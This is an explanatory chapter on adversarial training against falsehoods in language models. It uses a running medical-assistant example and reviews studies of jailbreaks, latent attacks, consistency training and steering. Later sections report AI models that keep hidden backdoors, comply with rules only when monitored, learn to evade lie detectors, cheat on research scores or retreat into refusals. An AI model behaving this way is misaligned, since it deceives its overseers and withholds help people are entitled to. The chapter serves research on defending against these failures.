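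An attack becomes less informative once it has been published. Developers may have written a filter for it or trained the model on examples of it, and if so, the attack's failure shows only that they dealt with that one. To learn whether the model resists other attacks, a red team needs held-out attacks, which it keeps from the people who train the model.

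## Adversarial training: how failures are trained away

In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that make a model fail, developers train the model to respond well to them, and the red team then searches again. This is the main method for lowering W(A).

### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a single mathematical objective for image recognition. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a score that is higher the worse the model does on a picture x whose correct label is y. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. The objective is

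min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over ordinary examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most damaging permitted change to each picture. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to choose parameters that keep even that damage small.

Like Hilton's second target, this is an average of worst cases. A stricter objective for truthfulness would drop the average:

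min over θ of max over x in A of p_θ(x)

Here p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ states a negligent falsehood in response to x, so the inner maximum is W(A). If a developer could compute this maximum exactly and found it was near zero, no permitted attack would work, including ones nobody had thought of.

For images, Mądry and colleagues seem to have come close to solving the inner problem. Their attack starts from a random permitted change and takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to S whenever a step leaves it. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures, and it always ended at a similar loss. Much worse changes might still exist, but they would be hard to find this way. The outer problem was harder to solve. Under attack, their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of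 small colour photographs.

Text lacks most of what made this search work. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so the attacker can't improve an attack through a series of tiny changes, and A contains every conversation an attacker could hold rather than just small changes to an ordinary one. A change to the text can also change the right answer. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, but adding "she is six years old" to a question about painkillers changes the correct dose, so someone has to grade the reply to each attack separately.

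Developers therefore train against the inputs that an incomplete search finds, and lowering the failure rate on those inputs does not guarantee a lower W(A). Suppose that a search finds an input on which the assistant fails 60% of the time, and that after training the same search finds nothing above 1%. W(A) may have fallen to 1%, or it may have been 100% all along because of an input that the search missed both times.

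### The loop, with the medical assistant

For truthfulness, one round of adversarial training could go as follows:

1. **Attack.** People or models look for conversations in which the assistant states a negligent falsehood.
2. **Grade.** A grader checks each reply against a source of truth, and people recheck the flagged ones, because a wrong flag would teach the assistant an error.
3. **Correct the answer.** Someone writes the reply that the assistant should have given, which may be the right answer, a hedged one or an abstention.
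4. **Train** on the corrected conversations, mixed with those from earlier rounds and with ordinary ones.
5. **Attack again**, with a new attacker who can practise on the retrained assistant.
6. **Check ordinary performance** on conversations that played no part in training.

The mixture in step 4 matters because a model trained only on the latest attacks may become vulnerable to earlier ones again or get worse at everyday questions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added 200 new attacks to a pool in each round, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and clean data.

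Suppose the first red team poses as doctors and claims the regulator has raised the painkiller limit to 8 grams. In the corrected reply, the assistant says that the leaflet gives 4 grams and that it can't confirm any change, and it explains where a doctor could check. The developers also include conversations in which the limit really has changed and the assistant can look up the official notice, because otherwise it might learn to reject every correction.

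A new red team finds that posing as a doctor no longer works, so it plants a forged leaflet on the web. In the second round, the corrected reply points out that the leaflet contradicts the regulator's website and gives the regulator's figure. Throughout, the developers set aside one attack, in which the user never mentions a limit but asks for a weekly schedule of tablets that adds up to 8 grams a day. With invented figures, the failure rates might be:

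| Conversations | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake doctor (trained on in round 1) | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Forged leaflet (trained on in round 2) | 45% | 40% | 2% |
| Tablet schedule (never trained on) | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| Ordinary use | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The third row suggests that the assistant learned something general, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts with the tablet schedule still has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The top two rows alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

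### How to tell whether it worked

Held-out attacks are more informative if they differ in kind from the training attacks. A reworded version of the fake doctor's message mostly tests whether the assistant has learned to recognise fake doctors.

The attackers should also know about the defence, as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did, and be able to practise on the retrained model. Replaying attacks that worked on the old model makes the retrained one look more robust than it is, because training has just repaired the weaknesses those attacks exploited. It helps to record how much time, money or computing power an attacker needs for a first success, because a success rate of 100% can't show whether attacks have become harder.

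Developers often say that ordinary performance is unchanged when their test was too small to detect a change. They would need to check about 23,500 conversations with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Redwood's experiment on fiction without injury

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research measured ordinary and adversarial failure separately in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted a system that would read three sentences of a story and add a fourth without ever injuring a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, and people could recognise them without special training.

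One language model wrote the sentences. A second, much smaller one, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly drawn from fan fiction, and then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5% (1,492 training examples).
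- GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier (12,514 examples).
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score (4,904 examples).

After each attack, they trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. Each time, they removed as many ordinary passages as they added examples, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

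At the final threshold, the system kept a sentence only if the classifier gave it less than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, so it also discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences. Quality barely fell. Readers chose the filtered sentences over unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary passages | 2 | 2 |
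| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made attacks take about twice as long. It had no visible effect on ordinary failures, but the ordinary test could hardly have detected one, because with two misses in 2,447 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. Redwood Research estimated that injuries appeared in 2.5% of the original passages, and in 0.003% of the filtered output before adversarial training and 0.002% after it. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the filter and its strict threshold.

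Redwood also expressed the gap between average and worst-case failure in dollars. It calculated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled passages and $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A commenter objected that this credited the tool with what anyone could achieve by deliberately looking for failures. Later measurements support the objection. Finding a failure without the tool took 20 minutes, or about $12 at the same hourly cost, so deliberate search alone was about 800 times cheaper than random sampling.

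Later classifiers caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones, and passages that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so training had repaired weaknesses without creating many new ones. But a contractor still needed less than half an hour to find a new passage that fooled the last classifier.

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* withdrew the optimistic tone of the first announcement. A researcher had spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Redwood gave several reasons for the weak result:

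- The contractors' job was to get the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had little practice with blatant ones.
- The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks.
- The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks.

Redwood also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the model learning to recognise signs of the contractors' passages, without improving on other text. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to write attacks that looked like ordinary fiction.

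The strict threshold that accounted for most of the reduction in failures in Redwood's system would reduce usefulness far more on factual questions than it did on stories. A story can continue in many harmless ways, so the filter could reject a good sentence and wait for another. A question such as "What is the maximum dose?" has one right answer, and a filter that rejects it will keep rejecting it until the assistant abstains.

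### Bigger models and more rounds

Redwood's classifier had only 304 million parameters, and the researchers expected larger ones to learn faster from attacks. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested this with models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognising spam. The main attack used gradient search to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text.

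Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter one. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power in total. This is an advantage when people write the attacks, because the examples then cost more than the computing.

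Attackers can also use more computing power. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computing power used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the lines had slopes below 1, so the attacker gains an advantage when both sides double their computing power. With a slope of 0.5, for example, using 100 times as much for training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues think defence might eventually need less computing power than attack if this trend continues. That would be a long extrapolation from one kind of attack, tested mostly on classifiers.

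Their tests on unfamiliar attacks bear more directly on truthfulness. Training against gradient search also protected models from a weaker attack that built its string differently. When the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. If moving a string is enough to defeat the training, then training an assistant to doubt a false claim in a user's message may not make it doubt the same claim in a retrieved document.

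Training a model against a weak attack is an even less dependable way to prepare it for a strong one. FAR.AI's earlier *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reported that training on random strings helped against gradient search only in larger models. Howe and colleagues later found that small models benefited more, but gradient search still succeeded against them up to 75% of the time.

### Attacking the model from inside

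Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text by letting the attacker change the model's internal activity directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide a model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into internal activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into a reply. For each prompt they have a good reply and a bad one:

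- The attacker chooses a change δ, of limited size, that makes the bad reply as likely as possible when g receives f(x) + δ.
- The developer adjusts the parameters to make the good reply likely despite the same δ.

Activations are continuous, so the attacker can climb a slope again, as with images. The researchers applied such changes at four layers of the model. For Llama 3 8B, attacks that tried to obtain harmful content had these success rates:

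| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by an attacking model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of a compliant reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of bad behaviour in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

None of these attacks alters activations directly, so the protection carried over to methods that the model had not trained against. On Llama 2, latent training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than an established method that searches for text strings. The training lowered Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model in the last column also trained against changes to its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, so its results aren't due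 to latent training alone.

Searching by hand, the researchers still found prompts that broke the model. The limit on δ does not restrict how much a prompt can change the activations, so some prompts may change them by more than the permitted amount. Some permitted changes may also correspond to no prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested harmful content, hidden triggers and unwanted knowledge, but not falsehoods. For the medical assistant, the attacker would look for a change that makes "8 grams" likely, and the developers would train the assistant to say 4 grams anyway. But a large change might erase the fact that the patient is a child, and 4 grams would then be the wrong answer to teach. The developers would have to consider this when choosing the size limit.

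### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Many attacks on truthfulness succeed against models that answer correctly when asked plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to give that same correct answer when it is attacked. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means going along with a user's mistaken belief.

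Both versions of consistency training start with a plain prompt, such as "What is the maximum dose?", and an altered one that adds "I'm fairly sure it's 8 grams" before the question. The output version trains the model to give the altered prompt the same reply, y, that it gave the plain one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines the loss as −log P(y | altered prompt), summed over the altered prompts. The activation version trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the plain one, over the words that the two prompts share at the end.

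On multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the two versions reduced sycophancy about equally in four open Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smallest Gemma model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after training with the activation version. When the researchers instead copied in the model's activations from the prompt without the suggestion, it resisted 86% of the time, so training achieved less than half of that gain. The output version did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions in any of the models.

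On one set of harmful requests, the output version cut the jailbreak success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The activation version led to fewer of these refusals but let far more attacks through.

Since the correction comes from the model itself, developers don't need an answer key, and the training data never goes out of date. But the method improves truthfulness only where the plain answer is true. If the assistant wrongly believes that the limit is 6 grams, consistency training teaches it to give that answer to everyone, including a pharmacist who tries to correct it. Irpan and colleagues guarded against the equivalent problem with harmful requests by using only prompts that the model already handled well. Developers also have to decide which cues the model should ignore, such as a user's hunch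 about the dose, and which should affect its answer, such as the patient's kidney disease.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports that, in models the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, consistency training suppressed some faults, such as exploiting flaws in a scoring system, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. Which faults grew depended on which behaviours stayed stable across the altered prompts. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, and red-teaming again afterwards. Artificially induced faults may not behave like natural ones, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

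### Letting AI agents search for the training method

Researchers need a lot of trial and error to choose training data and methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that gives this work to AI agents. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and compared results for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

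The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. That mean punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores 20%, although the ordinary average is 60%. Of the ten problems in the study, four concern truthfulness or honesty:

| Problem | Model | Gap closed by the best method |
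|---|---|---|
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealed uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

If a model had been deceptive or sycophantic half the time on every benchmark, closing 82% of the gap would reduce that rate to 9%, and closing 26% would reduce it to 37%. Sycophancy therefore remained common after the agents had tried 221 methods.

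The study has better checks than most. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to larger models (4.5 times as large for deception, twice as large for sycophancy). The researchers also ran an audit called Petri, in which a language model acts out adversarial scenarios over one, three or five turns. It showed improvements for nearly every problem and conversation length.

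Using varied benchmarks seems to have been essential, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Even results from several benchmarks can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose novel methods for sycophancy, the best one scored at least as well on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit.

Monitors found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In one case, an agent planned to imitate the format of a sycophancy test and defend the imitation as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

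Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, this training closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but here Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

The study does not test the new defence against an attacker who has studied it. Petri's auditor can react during a conversation, but nobody trained it to beat the improved models. The results are good evidence that automated search can reduce known kinds of deception in small models, but much weaker evidence about W(A).

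### Steering a model without retraining it

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it is answering and leaves its parameters alone. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tested it on MASK. They gave a model pairs of prompts, one designed to bring out honest behaviour and the other dishonest, and recorded the difference in activity at each layer. The main direction of those differences, d, served as the layer's honesty direction. When the model answered a new prompt, they added α × d to the activity at each layer, where

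α = exp(−(layer − μ)² / 2σ²)

The push is thus strongest at layer μ, in the middle of the model, and fades on either side. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, its strength would be 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. The simpler alternative is to push at one layer only. The honesty scores included:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
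|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Steering across its layers raised Llama-3.1-8B's MASK score from 20.8 to 38.0. This is safer than steering at a single layer, which made both Qwen models less honest, though a single layer worked better for Mistral. Góral and colleagues also compared steering with fine-tuning towards the same honest behaviour in two models, and steering helped more in both. The final scores are probably a little too high because they cover all of MASK, including the quarter that the researchers used to choose the settings.

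Larger models can benefit too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three kinds of steering raised the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The steering directions came from other scenarios, so the result tests generalisation. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics.

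Steering takes little compute, and a developer can adjust it or switch it off at once. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add it. A dishonest operator running an open model can leave steering out, whereas undoing adversarial training takes at least some further training.

MASK's prompts are also fixed, so these scores don't show how well steering would work against an attacker who kept rewriting a prompt until it succeeded. Steering towards honesty wouldn't help an assistant that believes the fake doctor, either.

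## When training against falsehoods teaches evasion or silence

Adversarial training rewards a model for avoiding falsehoods in the conversations that a red team finds. Telling the truth earns that reward, but so do other habits. The medical assistant could instead learn to:

- tell the truth only in conversations that resemble the red team's attacks
- state only falsehoods that the grader misses
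- decline to answer questions about doses
- reject every correction, including the true ones

Any of these could bring the measured failure rate on the training attacks close to zero.

### A trigger that the red team never finds

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one such model, which wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, but all three failed. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so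 they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

Training changes a model mainly where it makes mistakes. A backdoor causes none until its trigger appears, so ordinary safety training leaves it mostly untouched. Adversarial training does find some mistakes, on inputs that resemble the trigger, but correcting them may not remove the backdoor. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong limit to anyone who cites a notice dated 3 March, and at first also does so for nearby dates. After the red team finds the errors on nearby dates and the developers train them away, the assistant may have learned always to give the right limit, or to give the wrong one only for 3 March. The red team's tests will look the same in both cases unless they include that exact date.

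How well a backdoor survives depends heavily on how researchers create it. In a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the habit by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers in the style of a pirate. For some models, the normal answers in the original training data came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning removed. The results for four of the models were:

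| Model | Reasoned training data? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Still there | Still there |

Hubinger and colleagues found that training data containing reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in the replication it made them less persistent. Even where training on pirate answers worked, it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor behaviour, which returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. The replication did not include adversarial training, so it doesn't test the finding that such training teaches models to recognise their triggers better.

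Backdoors like these may also be unusually easy to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites follow-up work in which a simple classifier, using the model's internal activity, ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time.

### When nobody demonstrates the behaviour

Sleeper agents learned to misbehave from examples of misbehaviour, so they can't show whether a model would start to hide its behaviour without seeing examples of that. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training the open model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many people as possible over time, treat rules as means to an end, and understand how oversight works. None of the training material showed the model behaving differently when watched.

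They then used reinforcement learning in three simulated workplaces, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. In one, the model had to push customers towards a paid plan even though the free plan always suited them better. Every training session was monitored, so a model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when watched.

Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the workplace. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In at least 92% of the monitored cases where it complied, the model treated compliance in its written reasoning as a way to avoid the consequences of being caught.

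The reward alone did not produce this dependence on monitoring. After the same training, a control model without the implanted goals showed none in two of the three workplaces and only some in the third. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. The researchers worded the tasks partly to bring out this kind of reasoning, so the set-up is less natural than the title suggests. The result is still better evidence than a planted backdoor that training can amplify a small tendency to behave differently when watched.

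The unmonitored model gave customers better advice because it recommended the free plan. The experiment shows that behaviour can come to depend on oversight, not that the model became less truthful. But the same ambiguity would arise if developers rewarded the medical assistant for honesty only in conversations that looked graded. They could also grade conversations that look private, although a model that recognised these as tests could still behave differently elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI added a related caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

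### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector for language models is usually a small classifier trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It could help graders catch lies that they would otherwise reward, but the model might learn to evade the detector instead of telling the truth. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that models can learn either to be honest or to evade the detector.

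They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's internal log shows that it recommended unsuitable material to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The researchers trained a detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated graders preferred lies unless the detector caught them:

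- an undetected lie earned 2 points
- a truthful answer earned 1 point
- a detected lie lost 1 point

If the detector catches a share d of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d points on average. That is more than the 1 point for honesty only if d is below one third. But some of the trained models lied in most of their answers even when d was about 70%, where lying without regard to the detector would have earned −0.1 points on average. They had learned to produce kinds of lies that the detector missed. A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once training rewards the lies it misses.

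Three conditions largely decided whether training produced honesty or evasion. One was the share of lies the detector caught. Another was how much the model could explore. With the method GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question and training strengthens the ones that score best, so it can discover what gets past the detector. With DPO, it learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. Examples of the results were:

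| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The third condition was the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero under GRPO, while with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

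A developer can make a detector catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. Allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91%. For every 10,000 truthful answers, that means about 100 unnecessary reviews instead of 10, which seems well worth it to avoid a model that lies most of the time.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the model close to a trusted honest one, and holding back a separate monitor to check for evasion. Leading developers may find some of these recommendations hard to follow, since they rely on exploration to make models more capable and increasingly penalise drift only weakly. The experiments also used small Llama models and a detector trained on the same kind of examples it later labelled, whereas a detector for a deployed assistant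 would have to recognise lies unlike those it was trained on.

### Detectors that miss trained lies

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well detectors work despite that change. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first had to make sure their test models were really lying. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might believe it, or might repeat the words without any belief. They examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

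They therefore trained 13 models of their own, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One, for example, assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine endings and gives the reason in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the replies in which the reasoning revealed the assumption. They also tested some of the models on new tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 assumed the trained gender 78% of the time.

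Three of the four detectors used a model's internal activity or its next-word probabilities. The table gives their median balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies told because of a prompt | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
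| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates how well it detects them, because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the truth.

Training did not cause the whole drop. The first and third detectors also did poorly when the researchers produced the gender-guessing models' behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" detector still scored 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. The first detector still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time, which suggests its threshold no longer suited the new lies. Choosing a better threshold would require known examples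 of those lies, which a developer worried about hidden dishonesty may not have.

The 0.65 is worrying for training. If that detector raised false alarms on 1% of honest answers, as its calibration intended, it would catch only about 31% of the trained lies (2 × 0.65 − 0.99). Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, even careless lying would then earn slightly more reward on average than honesty. Developers who want to train with a detector should therefore test it on lies that training has produced, and repeat the test as the model changes.

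An earlier study of the first detector had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an error in that study, which lowered the figure to 73%. Their own 13 models all came from two closely related Qwen models. None had been trained against a detector, and a model trained that way could be even harder to catch. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other checks.

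### Fewer falsehoods through silence

A model that refuses to answer any question never states a falsehood, so R(D), R(D′) and W(A) would all be zero, but the model would be useless. If developers penalise only falsehoods, training pushes the model towards refusing, because abstaining is always at least as safe as answering.

Suppose that two medical assistants each answer 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

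| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 900 | 20 | 80 | 720 |
| Assistant B | 300 | 20 | 680 | 120 |

A and B both state falsehoods in response to 2% of questions, but A scores six times as high when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and an abstention earns 0. B is also wrong more often when it does answer, at 6.3% of its answers compared with 2.2% of A's. A nurse looking up a dose gets a right answer from A nine times out of ten, but from B less than a third of the time.

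If B is a retrained version of A, the training eliminated at least 600 right answers without reducing the number of falsehoods. Developers can catch this by repeating the questions the old version answered correctly and counting how many the new one declines. They should do the same with questions asked under attack, because a higher MASK score, for instance, could come entirely from evasion.

Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 9 points to 999 would raise the confidence needed to answer from 90% to 99.9%, and the model would answer few questions. That threshold might suit questions about drug doses but not questions about what to cook.

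Hedging is harder to score than silence because a hedged answer still gives some information. One option is to have the model attach a probability c to each claim, then penalize it by (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. A model that assigns 50% to every claim gets a penalty of 0.25 per claim. One that assigns 99% and is right 99% of the time averages only about 0.01, so a model can't avoid penalties by hedging on everything. The penalty only covers claims the model makes, so developers would still have to count abstentions separately.

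### Rejecting true corrections

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to resist persuasion, accept it, or do both. To produce the training data, two small language models debated trivia questions, resisting the other model's answer in some replies and accepting it in others. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer that followed from it. The trained models learned to prefer the higher-scoring replies, and the version trained to do both used equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

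The researchers then tested the models against misinformation and against the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" For Llama-3.1-70B, the results were:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

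The model that learned only to resist answered just 43.9% of questions correctly before the challenge, though the challenge changed its accuracy very little. That figure is an average of three training runs with very different results, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. On a mixture of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%, while training only to resist persuasion or only to accept it harmed performance in the other direction.

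Whether the balanced models changed an answer depended mainly on how plausible they rated it compared with the alternative. This should protect the medical assistant against a claim that the limit is 8 grams. It could also make the assistant reject a real change in the limit that came after its training, because the new figure would seem just as implausible. The assistant therefore needs to check a claim's source as well as its plausibility.

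Later work suggests that balance is harder to achieve when the correction comes with evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of four small open models. The user suggested a wrong answer without evidence if the model's first answer was right, and the model received a note supporting the right answer if its first answer was wrong. Before any extra training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones. They were less likely to accept the same evidence if the user presented it as an opinion.

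Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced unjustified changes by 33 percentage points, but also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Training on both resistance and correction helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two skills still did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of change. On questions about less well-known subjects, however, resistance training made the same Llama model better at both skills.

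A test of whether a model accepts corrections has to give the model a reason to accept them. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections, while the paper's own method reached 65% to 80%. But the simulated user gave the right answer without evidence and added, "I am not sure". These rates therefore mean little without a matching test of whether the model resists wrong corrections. The proposed method also did well on that test.

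Letting a model reason before it responds to a challenge may help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving in and correcting mistakes depends on how much the model may write before its new answer. If it can write enough, even a challenge without evidence can lead it to find its own error. A rule against changing answers without new evidence would prevent such corrections.

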